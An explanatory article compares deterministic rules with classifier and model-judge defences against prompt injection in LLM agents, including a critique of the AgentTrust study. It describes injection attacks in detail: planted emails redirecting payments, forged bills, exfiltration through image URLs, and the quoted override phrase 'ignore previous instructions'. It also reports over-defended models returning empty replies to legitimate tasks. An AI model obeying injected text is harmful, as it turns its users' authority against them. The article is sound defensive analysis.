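# Probabilistic and Semantic Defences for LLM Agents Compared with Deterministic Rules

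## Agents, prompt injection and the two kinds of control

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools such as an email account, a web browser or a payment system. Because the agent reads text that strangers can write and acts with its user's authority, a stranger may be able to steer its actions by planting instructions in that text. Developers call this attack prompt injection and defend against it with two broad kinds of control. Deterministic controls are checks in ordinary code that always return the same result for the same input and state, such as a block on any payment above a limit. Semantic controls depend on the meaning of a text or an action. They usually use a trained model to estimate whether an email contains planted instructions or whether a payment fits the user's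 request.

Large developers use both kinds of control. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) argues that classical restrictions lack the contextual awareness a versatile agent needs, and that a model's own judgment is still too easy to manipulate to be the only defence.

### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that an agent differs from a fixed script because the model decides its own steps. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs to ask a person.

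A user tells an assistant with access to a mailbox and a bank account: "Pay the electricity bill that came this morning." The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request enter the model's context, the text from which it predicts. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request, to search the inbox. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model takes an amount and an account number from the bill and outputs another tool call to send the money. The bank's confirmation is added to the context, and the model reports to the user. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle with two optional stages added, a lookup in a document database and written reasoning. It attributes the weakness that prompt injection exploits to the shared context, where trusted instructions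 and untrusted tool results sit in one sequence with only textual separators between them.

Suppose the inbox search also returns an email from a stranger that tells the assistant to transfer money to another account. If the model treats that instruction as part of its task, its next tool call is a transfer to the attacker. The request is well formed and uses valid credentials, and nobody has broken into the mail server or the bank. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents, includes cases like this, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to their own account.

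The assistant cannot protect itself by ignoring what it reads, because it has to take the amount and the account number from the bill. An attacker may therefore not need to plant an instruction, since a forged bill with the wrong account number could be enough. Wang and colleagues call this parameter manipulation, where the agent picks the tool the user wanted but fills in a value the attacker chose.

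### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions or misleading content in material the agent will read while working for somebody else. Microsoft (2025) lists web pages, emails, shared documents and data returned by tools as possible carriers, along with images, audio and video if the model accepts them. The indirect form is more serious for agents because the attacker gains the use of the victim's permissions. Microsoft divides the resulting harm into theft of the user's data and actions the user never intended. It also notes that much injected text does no damage. Any document in the context influences the output, but Microsoft counts a case as a vulnerability only when that influence has a security impact.

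Early injections could be as simple as a direct order written into a Wikipedia article. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu report that the most effective attacks now look more like social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories. Their example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It read like routine office correspondence about a restructuring, and in testing it worked 50% of the time with one particular user request. They argue that detecting such an email is about as hard as detecting a lie, and that detection software often lacks the necessary context.

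### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have met a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a fixed query with slots left open, and supplies the visitor's text separately as a value for a slot. The database never interprets that text as a command, whatever it contains.

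This works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Their employer, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on deterministic controls and so has a stake in the argument, but David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the same technical point independently in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that a model has no internal categories of "data" and "instruction" and only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prefer some instructions, or mark passages as data, but the underlying technology still does not contain the distinction.

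He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and he calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. His argument is about how models are built, and it supports only the conclusion that no parser stands between the attacker's words and the model's next step. How often a well-trained model will go wrong still has to be measured.

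Tool calls, which come later in the loop, do have a grammar. Each call has a name and labelled fields, such as a recipient and an amount, that ordinary code can parse exactly. Tool calls are therefore well suited to deterministic controls, although the call alone does not show whether the recipient's account number came from the user or from a stranger's email.

### Where a control can sit

A developer can place a control on what the agent reads, inside the model, or on the tool call before it runs. Wang and colleagues group 41 papers on defences in roughly this way, with 18 on text going into or out of the model, 7 on the model itself and 16 on the execution of actions.

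A deterministic control on what an agent reads can withhold material from it entirely. For example, an organisation using Microsoft 365 Copilot can label files and set a policy that stops the assistant from summarising files with a given label. A semantic control can use an input filter, which is a classifier that screens incoming text for injected instructions. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a filter of this kind, trained on known injection techniques in several languages.

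No control inside the model is deterministic. Developers can train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore planted instructions, as Díaz and colleagues describe, or they can help it tell sources apart. Microsoft's Spotlighting does the latter. In one version, code inserts a special character between all the words of an untrusted document, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked that way. Microsoft classes the technique as probabilistic because, although code does the marking, the protection depends on the model following the system prompt. Similarly, a model may not follow "Never pay more than $500" in its system prompt, whereas a limit enforced by the payment software holds whatever the model outputs.

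One deterministic control on the tool call is what Google calls a policy engine, which intercepts each proposed action and checks it against rules fixed in advance. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. The rules can also depend on the agent's earlier actions, for instance by blocking external email just after the agent has processed data from a suspicious source. A semantic control on the tool call is an action judge, a model that decides whether the proposed call fits the user's request. Wang and colleagues tested one, Task Shield, and found that the agent took about three times as long with it as without, because the judge adds model calls.

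OpenAI's security engineers describe prompt injection using the older terms "source" and "sink". An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A filter on incoming mail works at the source. ChatGPT's Safe Url mechanism works at the sink. It checks whether information from the conversation would go to a third party, and if so, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

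### Three properties behind the word "deterministic"

Microsoft defines a probabilistic defence as one that, because of randomness in the system, makes an attack less likely but does not stop every instance. It defines a deterministic defence as one that guarantees a particular attack will fail. These definitions link randomness to the lack of a guarantee, but either can occur without the other. It helps to ask separately whether a control gives the same verdict on the same input, what it examines, and whether it supports a guarantee.

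Repeatability is largely an engineering matter. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, reports a test in which they sent one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks its most probable next token. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 went one way and 8 the other. The answers varied because of the server's workload. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This produces tiny discrepancies that occasionally change which token the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job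 that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

Díaz and colleagues describe model-based defences as non-deterministic and unable to provide absolute guarantees. Engineers can remove the non-determinism, but this would not guarantee protection against attacks. A developer could run an action judge that gives the same verdict on the same tool call every time, but it would also repeat its mistakes. An email that got past it once would get past it on every later attempt.

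A control can examine form, origin or meaning. Form covers the characters in a text, the name of a tool or the size of a payment. Origin is the record of where a piece of data came from, which provenance rules use to decide what that data may influence. Meaning covers what a text asks for, or whether a payment is the one the user intended. "Semantic" describes what a control examines, while "probabilistic" describes its output or how its error rate is known. The two properties usually occur together, but a filter that blocks text for being statistically improbable produces a score without considering what the text means.

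A guarantee covers every case of a defined kind. Code can guarantee that no purchase above $500 goes through if the code is correct and every purchase passes through it. A component that checks every tool call against a policy, and that the agent cannot bypass, is called a reference monitor. The same code cannot guarantee that every purchase is one the user wanted, because the tool call does not record what the user wants. It would allow a $90 payment to an attacker, which is below both thresholds in Google's illustration, and block a $600 payment for a boiler the user wants.

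A rule can also be perfectly repeatable and aimed at the wrong thing. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. The filter is guaranteed to keep that exact string from the model, but not to stop injections, and it will also block a security newsletter that quotes the phrase. Microsoft made better use of a fixed rule after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through the web address of an image in the assistant's reply. Microsoft blocked that route in code, so it stays shut even when an injection succeeds, though other routes need their own rules.

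### Measuring a control

Four rates recur in the evidence. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs or actions that a control lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Clean utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when no attack is present. The example below uses invented counts for an agent tested with and without an input filter that stops any task it flags.

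| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the filter | – | 80 |
| Attacker's goal achieved | 30 | 6 |
| Ordinary tasks | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged by the filter | – | 20 |
| Completed | 160 | 144 |

The filter misses 20 of 100 attacks, a false negative rate of 20%. The agent carries out only 6 of those 20 injections, so the attack success rate is 6%, compared with 30% without the filter. The filter also flags 20 of 200 harmless tasks, a false positive rate of 10%. Clean utility falls by only 8 percentage points, from 80% to 72%, because the agent would have failed 4 of the 20 flagged tasks anyway.

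The table counts one verdict per task, but a filter usually checks every piece of text the agent reads, so a low error rate per check can still interrupt many tasks. Some AgentDojo tasks need up to 18 tool calls. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 17% of 18-call tasks.

Debenedetti and colleagues use code to check whether an attack succeeded, by inspecting the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards. They avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

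A low attack success rate means little unless clean utility is also reported, since an agent that refuses every task is immune to attack. In one test in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, an input filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from below 10% to 0.0%, but clean utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Deterministic controls can also reduce utility. When Wang and colleagues tested Progent, which checks tool calls against explicit privilege rules, it nearly eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool, but the agent completed fewer than 30% of its ordinary tasks.

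## Why fixed rules miss attacks that depend on meaning

Some dangerous actions can be recognised from their text. An agent that runs `rm -rf /`, a command to delete every file on a machine, is almost certainly making a mistake or serving an attacker, so a rule that blocks that text will rarely stop anything useful. Other commands are routine in one situation and damaging in another. For example, `kubectl get secret` reads passwords and keys from Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. An agent might use it to find out why an application cannot log in to its database, or to steal the password.

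Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, calls a threat lexical if the danger lies in a stable piece of text, and semantic if it depends on where data is going, what it contains, how much of it the agent takes, or why. Yang argues that rules can handle lexical threats but that no number of rules can handle semantic ones. This claim rests partly on logic and partly on an experiment. The logic holds for fewer cases than Yang suggests, and the experiment mostly tests the cases where it doesn't hold.

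### The argument from identical text

A pattern rule takes the text of an action and returns a verdict, and the same text always gets the same verdict. If a harmless action and a harmful one have identical text, the rule either allows both and misses the attack, or blocks both and raises a false alarm. Adding more rules does not help, because any set of rules based only on this text still gives both actions the same verdict.

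A fixed rule's error rate on *s* depends on how often *s* is harmful. Let *p* be the share of occurrences that are harmful. A rule that allows *s* is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and a rule that blocks it is wrong in 1 − *p*, so no rule can have an error rate on *s* below the smaller of the two. For `rm -rf /`, *p* is close to 1 and blocking is nearly always right. Suppose instead that 3 of every 100 secret reads are thefts. Allowing them all gives an error rate of only 3%, but every theft succeeds. Blocking them all stops the thefts but also stops 97 legitimate reads. The difference between lexical and semantic threats is therefore one of degree, and it varies with the agent, since a travel-booking agent has far less reason to read a secret than an engineer's agent does.

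A list of approved addresses can block some data theft, but not all of it. An agent can use `curl`, a command that transfers data over the web, to send usage statistics (telemetry) to its company's monitoring service or stolen credentials to an attacker. The list can separate these two commands because they normally contain different addresses. It fails when the credentials go to an approved address, such as a part of the company's file store that the attacker controls. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit. A static rule can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but cannot stop it from sharing too much with an approved one, such as giving a user's medical details to a restaurant-booking service.

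Yang gives five such pairs, and only the two secret reads are identical character for character. In the database pair, one query fetches a hundred rows and the other copies a whole table to an outside machine. In the software pair, the harmful package has a slightly misspelt name. A rule could use these differences if its author had foreseen them or had a list of genuine package names. Rules miss such attacks because nobody can foresee everything, which is a serious practical problem but doesn't make it logically impossible for a rule to catch them.

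Fixed permissions on whole tools have the same problem. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on a policy engine for agents, gives the example of a `send_money` tool. Using it is right if the user asked the agent to refund a friend, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A policy written before anyone knows the task has to allow both uses or block both. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested two fixed policies on an agent with 20 file and email tasks. The agent finished none when the policy blocked every change. It finished 12.2 on average when the policy allowed everything except deletion, but that policy did not stop it from following a planted message's instruction to forward security emails.

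For the paper *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), one author wrote a plausible legitimate scenario for each of the 45 injected tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, which tests agents that use websites. Changing the recipient of a recurring payment, for example, might be theft or might follow a change in the user's rent arrangements. Siu and colleagues conclude that classifiers which examine only content have the same limit as rules, because the text of a command does not show who had the authority to give it.

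The exercise shows that every case has an innocent reading, but not that such readings are common. In one scenario, a user moves $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 to stay within daily transfer limits. If nearly everyone who splits transfers this way is a thief, *p* is high and a check on content alone will do well.

### The AgentTrust experiment

Yang, an independent researcher, built AgentTrust to check each action before an agent carries it out. It returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn (run the action but alert the operator), review (hold it for a person) or block. Yang's first *AgentTrust* paper (May 2026) describes a set of 170 rules and the two collections of test cases used to develop it. On 300 scenarios that Yang wrote and labelled, accuracy rose from 44.3% with 22 rules to 97.7% with 86. Yang then wrote 630 more scenarios, added rules to fix the gaps they exposed, and tested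 the updated rules on the same 630. The rules get about 95% of verdicts right on both collections, which mainly shows that a person can write rules for cases they have already seen.

Some of the remaining misses had little to do with meaning. An attacker can disguise a dangerous command by encoding it, so AgentTrust includes ordinary code that undoes common disguises before the rules run. When Yang switched that code off, the share of dangerous actions that got through on the 630 scenarios rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Yang attributed only two of the nine wrong verdicts on the 300 scenarios to missing semantic context. The others involved misspelt package names or deeper layers of disguise.

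For the June study, Yang assembled 189 new actions independently of the rules and held them back for testing. A second annotator, who was not an author, relabelled them without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yang deliberately weighted the corpus towards attacks and semantic cases.

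Anticipating the objection that 170 rules were too few, Yang used separate development examples to write an extra pack of rules for cloud services, Kubernetes and build pipelines (the software that tests and releases code). Five language models also judged the actions, each working alone. In the results below, a verdict counts as accurate only if it matches the label exactly. A false positive is any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action, and a false negative is "allow" or "warn" on a dangerous one.

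| Control | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| 170 rules plus cloud pack | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

The rules that had scored 95% on familiar cases missed more than half of the dangerous actions here and flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Three of the judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. Yang places a fourth, Haiku 4.5, in the same range, but it scored 75.7%. Yang's main evidence for a structural limit is the breakdown by category.

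| Category | Yang's label | 170 rules | Plus cloud pack | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence through the shell | Lexical | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| File and system configuration | Mixed | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Cloud identities and secrets | Mixed | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Outgoing network traffic | Semantic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Build pipelines | Semantic | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Software supply chain | Semantic | 50% | 50% | 80% |
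| Observability (monitoring) | Semantic | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Data and databases | Semantic | 29% | 29% | 86% |

The added rules improved two categories labelled "semantic", outgoing traffic by 13 points and build pipelines by 12, but did not improve three others, data, observability and the supply chain. Yang concludes that rules cannot cross the semantic boundary at all, but the two gains count against this. The three categories that did not improve are also largely outside the subjects the rule pack covers, so the result may partly reflect which subjects Yang chose for the new rules.

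The pack cut the false negative rate from 52.9% to 33.3% while the false positive rate stayed at 22.4%. This also weakens the argument, because if harmful and harmless actions shared their text, catching more attacks would have caused more false alarms. The additional attacks it caught must have contained some text that the harmless actions in the corpus did not.

Yang also reports that a "cheat" set of rules, supposedly tuned as hard as possible, reached only 47.6%. The set has four rules, which match invented domain names from the older scenarios, such as evil.com, so its failure on new cases doesn't show how well seriously written rules could perform.

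Yang reports that the rules did better on the 630 older scenarios, scoring 95.4% against 91.0% for the best judge alone. GPT-5.5 also flagged 19.7% of harmless actions. Yang had patched the rules on those same scenarios, so this comparison favours the rules, much as the new corpus favours the judges.

### The confidence gate, the cache and the memory

Yang's May version already included a judge, which reviewed every action that the rules had not blocked. The system took the more severe of the two verdicts. On the 300 scenarios, adding the judge cut the false negative rate from 5.4% to 0.8%, but it raised the false positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0% and lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 88.0%.

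The June version adds a confidence gate. The judge outputs a confidence score and can make a verdict more severe only if that score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the rules' verdict stands. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, accuracy on the 630 scenarios rose from 95.4% to 98.3% and the false negative rate fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, while the false positive rate stayed at 2.1%. These figures come from the best setting Yang found. Yang set the thresholds by hand, and each provider's models needed a different one.

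On the 189 new actions, the same arrangement reached only about 78%, less than a good judge alone. The gate lets the judge make verdicts stricter but never more lenient, so the judge could not remove the rules' many false alarms. Yang proposes giving the rules priority on traffic like the cases they were written for and the judge priority elsewhere. The operator must then work out which kind of traffic the agent is producing.

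Calling a large model for every doubtful action is slow and expensive, so Yang tested whether the system could store the judge's verdicts and reuse them. For each of 98 semantic actions, a cache found the most similar earlier action and returned its verdict. The returned verdict was right about 58% of the time, roughly the same as always guessing the most common verdict. Measuring similarity with a neural network did not help, and no group of closest matches reached 95% accuracy. The cache failed for the same reason that pattern rules do, which is that the action most similar to a theft is often harmless.

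Yang then gave the judge earlier cases as evidence, though it still made a fresh decision each time. Without this memory, the judge scored 70% on the 98 actions. With a memory of past judge verdicts it scored only 72%, because many of those verdicts were wrong, and its accuracy in the observability category fell from 81% to 78%. The best version stored a case only if two judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, agreed on it. They agreed on about 62% of cases, 97% of the stored verdicts were correct, and the judge's accuracy rose to 84%.

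That last number is odd because it exceeds the 79% reached by a memory containing only correct labels, which Yang treats as the ceiling. On 98 actions, a five-point difference is about five verdicts, so it could easily be chance, and the true gain from the two-judge rule is uncertain too. The two judges also come from the same company, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

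### What a judge needs to know

The argument from identical text also applies to model judges. A judge that receives only the string `kubectl get secret` has no more information than a rule, so any verdict it gives will be wrong in one of the two situations. Yang writes that no function of the string can tell the two situations apart, and such a judge is a function of the string.

Opus 4.8's accuracy of 85.2% limits how many of the 189 actions can have been true twins, meaning pairs that looked identical to the judge but needed opposite verdicts. If a share *q* of the actions were twins, a judge that treats identical inputs alike would get at least half of them wrong, so its accuracy could not exceed 1 − *q*/2. That means *q* was at most about 30%. For the rest of the corpus, a rule with access to the same information could in principle have made the same distinctions as the judge. The experiment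 is therefore mainly evidence that strong models recognise dangerous variations for which nobody has written a rule. That is a large practical advantage, but it is not the impossibility that Yang's argument describes.

When two actions are identical, a judge can do better than a rule only if it has other information, such as what the user asked for, where a value came from or what the agent did earlier. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a model judge receives the user's request, the proposed tool call, the origin of each argument, recent tool calls and short excerpts from any untrusted sources. The paper's example resembles the earlier electricity bill example. The bill contains an account number new to the agent, and neither the number nor its origin is enough to show whether the payment is legitimate.

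A judge without context tends to be too cautious. In Yang's May study, many false positives were routine jobs such as copying files to a staging server, where developers test software before releasing it. The judge had no information about the project's policies or which machines were safe to change.

In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) measured how much context helps a model detect attacks. They gave GPT-4o the records of more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs and had it score each one for signs of a successful attack. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen other run; guessing would give 50%. With the user's request and the full record of the run, GPT-4o reached 84.3%. Adding the agent's system prompt and description raised this to 89.7%. Replacing those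 two with an "intent profile", a structured summary of the agent's purpose, permitted work and limits, raised it to 94.9%. The profile also stated how far to trust the output of tools, which may account for some of the gain. Only 97 of the runs contained no attack, so the test is a poor guide to how often false alarms would occur in ordinary work.

More context does not always help much, however. Copty and colleagues also built a benchmark of 887 synthetic cases across 35 agents, in which a judge had to classify requests as legitimate, outside the agent's job, abusive or malicious. They scored it with macro-F1, which averages over the classes and penalises both misses and false alarms. The judge scored 43% with no information about the agent and 45% with the organisation's policies and the agent's configuration. It scored 79% with the intent profile, another model's summary of the same material.

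Rules can also depend on context. Tsai and Bagdasarian have a model write a new policy for each task and ordinary code enforce it, and *Sapien* takes a similar approach. Such a rule could let the agent read secrets while it is debugging a particular application and forbid this at all other times. The identical-text argument therefore applies only to checks that look at the action alone. But a person or a model still has to turn "find out why the app won't start" into a list of permitted actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that users cannot specify every permission before an open-ended task begins, and that purely programmatic rules are not expressive enough to determine whether an action fits what the user wants.

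Sometimes neither a rule nor a judge has the information needed to detect an attack. Reading a perfectly forged bill more carefully won't expose it, but comparing its account number with the supplier's known account might. But context can also be exploited. Tran and colleagues, who want to combine both kinds of control, warn that an attacker could get a harmful action approved by manipulating the context an agent supplies to a semantic check.

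### How much weight the study can bear

One person, Yang, designed AgentTrust, wrote its rules, assembled the test actions and ran the comparison. The second annotator reduces the risk of mislabelled cases, but not the risk that the choice of cases happens to suit the argument. Yang acknowledges much of this and says the absolute accuracies may not carry over to real traffic.

The sample is also small. Yang's percentages correspond to 58 harmless and 87 dangerous actions among the 189, with most of the remainder presumably labelled "warn". On that count, the cloud pack reduced the missed attacks from 46 to 29, and the three best judges differ by three verdicts in total. The gap between 48% and 85% is much too wide to be due to chance, but a flat score in a single category is weaker evidence because an average category has only about 24 actions.

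Yang's threat model includes an adversary who makes harmful actions look routine, but the test actions were fixed in advance, and no one revised them after seeing which ones a judge had caught. The 2.3% false negative rate therefore doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

Yang claims that the system never "hard-blocks" a harmless action and reports none blocked in a run of 45,000. That run was a replay that simulated 30 streams of traffic by repeatedly drawing on verdicts already recorded for the small corpus. For a single judge on the new corpus, the underlying evidence is zero blocks in 58 harmless actions, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. Yang presents the claim as a guarantee, but no code can enforce it because the system does not know which actions are harmless.

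The claim also leaves out warnings and reviews. DeepSeek blocked no harmless actions on the new corpus, but it gave 31% of them a warning or held them for review. Work can continue after a warning, but a review stops it until a person responds, which could take until morning if the agent is working overnight.

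## How classifiers and model judges work

Yang's judge was an ordinary large model that read a proposed action and returned a verdict. Developers have also built semantic controls for other points in the agent loop, from small filters that score incoming text to detectors that read the agent's internal state. The designs differ in what they examine and what happens after they flag something, and both affect how much harm a wrong verdict does.

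### Small filters on incoming text

The designs that need the least computation use an encoder, a type of language model that reads a whole passage and returns a score for each of a few labels instead of writing text. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes an early example from 2024. The company further trained DeBERTa, an encoder from Microsoft, on public collections of prompts and on injections based on research papers and security competitions. The filter takes a passage of English and outputs 0 for harmless or 1 for injection. Protect AI advises against using it on system prompts because it flags harmless ones.

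Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a newer filter of the same kind. Meta trained it on public data, injections that Meta generated and material from attacks on earlier versions. The filter reads at most 512 tokens at a time, less than a page of text, so code has to split longer documents and score each piece. It labels a text malicious only if the text contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped that label as "too broad to be useful". Even a filter that applied the narrower definition perfectly might therefore let through the office email that worked against ChatGPT in 2025.

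Small filters can also react too strongly to single words. Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard* that Protect AI's filter flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, apparently because it contained "ignore". They assembled 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks. The four open filters they tested classified fewer than 60% of these correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

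Li and Liu trained their own filter on about 77,000 examples, four-fifths of them harmless, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so each one the filter flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens and added them to the training data. In their 2024 tests, the filter averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless text and harmless text containing the trigger words. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the filter under its current name in *PIGuard*.

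These filters return only a label or a score. The developer's code determines what happens next, and it typically drops the text or stops the task. Either way, if the filter has flagged the electricity bill, the agent cannot pay it.

### Removing the injection

A sanitiser is meant to delete the injection and keep the rest of the text so that the task can continue. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do this. DataFilter reads the user's instruction and the untrusted text, then reproduces the text without the injection. It needs the user's instruction because some commands belong in the data. For example, AgentDojo includes an email listing the week's to-do items, and a filter that deleted every command would delete those too.

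To create training examples, the researchers took about 19,000 instructions, each paired with a text, and inserted an instruction from one example into the text of another. The correct output was the text without the inserted instruction. Training minimises −log *p*(*c* | *u*, *x*), where *u* is the user's instruction, *x* is the text with the injection and *c* is the clean text. This value is small when the model gives the clean text a high probability. The researchers also included untouched texts so that the model would learn to copy harmless material in full.

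Early versions of the filter sometimes deleted an injection and then invented an ending for the document, or repeated their output endlessly. Training on texts cut off midway reduced the invented endings, and a new end marker addressed the repetition. On average across several benchmarks, the finished filter cut attack success from over 40% to about 2% and lowered utility by about 1%. The researchers did not test attacks whose wording an algorithm had optimised.

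*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf model without further training. It prompts the model to detect whether a text contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected part. Code then finds those words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The model cannot add anything to the document this way, but a wrong answer can still remove text the agent needs.

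### Training the agent itself

Developers who control a model's weights can train it to ignore instructions in data. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy. As *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank the model's own, and tool results come last. *StruQ* (2024) uses ordinary code to put the prompt and untrusted data in separate sections, and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt.

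*SecAlign* (2024) trained the model to prefer responses that do the user's task over responses that obey an injected instruction. Each training example contains an injected instruction and one response of each kind. Let *a* be the probability of the first response under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model, and let *b* be the same ratio for the second response. Training minimises −log σ(β(log *a* − log *b*)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. This loss falls as *a* increases relative to *b*.

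Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) that SecAlign training could badly damage agents. SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, even when it was the user's request. When a user asked a Llama model trained this way to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

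Putting about half of the injections at the beginning raised the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the model completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. This gain also depended on training the model on its own answers. When it was trained on an older model's answers, it completed 15.5% of the tasks even when the injection positions varied. Chen and colleagues explain that training on another model's answers also pulls the agent towards that model's style.

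If the training works, the agent ignores the injection and continues without an extra model call, but it raises no alert about the attack. The design is partly deterministic, because well-written code can guarantee that untrusted text stays in the data section, but the training is probabilistic and only makes the model likely to ignore instructions there.

### Checking steps against the user's goal

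Task Shield (Jia et al., 2024) compares the agent's steps with what the user asked for. A language model extracts the instructions from the user's messages and stores them as goals. It also extracts instructions from the agent's plans, tool calls and tool results, and scores each one from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each goal. If an instruction's scores add up to 0, the system treats it as misaligned.

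Task Shield blocks misaligned tool calls and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's goals, so it can try another step. Suspicious tool results still reach the agent, with a warning attached. The judge needs no special training, and Jia and colleagues used the same model for the agent and the judge. Their cut-off is lenient, because a step passes if it scores above zero for even one goal.

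*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for agents with one narrow purpose, such as an assistant that answers only questions about recipes. The detector uses the model's hidden activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a request. The researchers ran 30 forbidden requests, each paired with a permitted one, through the model. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for permitted requests from the average for forbidden ones to get a direction *v*. A new request with activations *h* gets the score *h*·*v*/‖*v*‖, which measures how far *h* extends in that direction. The detector combines the scores from selected layers and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold.

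PVDetector relies on the model's activations still showing that a request is off-topic even when an attack gets the model to answer it. In one example, an attack got the recipe assistant to answer a question about recycling, but the reply also mentioned that the subject was outside the assistant's role. The method needs no second model and takes about a tenth of a second per request, but only developers with access to the activations can use it.

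In the main tests, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of attacks of any type. However, the attacks were in the user's own message, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch injections hidden in web pages or emails. A general assistant also has no narrow subject whose limits the detector could learn.

### Choosing a threshold

When a detector produces a score, the developer chooses the threshold above which text is flagged. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. When Wang and colleagues compared DataFilter with Prompt Guard 2, they set Prompt Guard 2's threshold at 0.5 because its scores are typically below 0.2 or above 0.8. In Meta's usage guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000.

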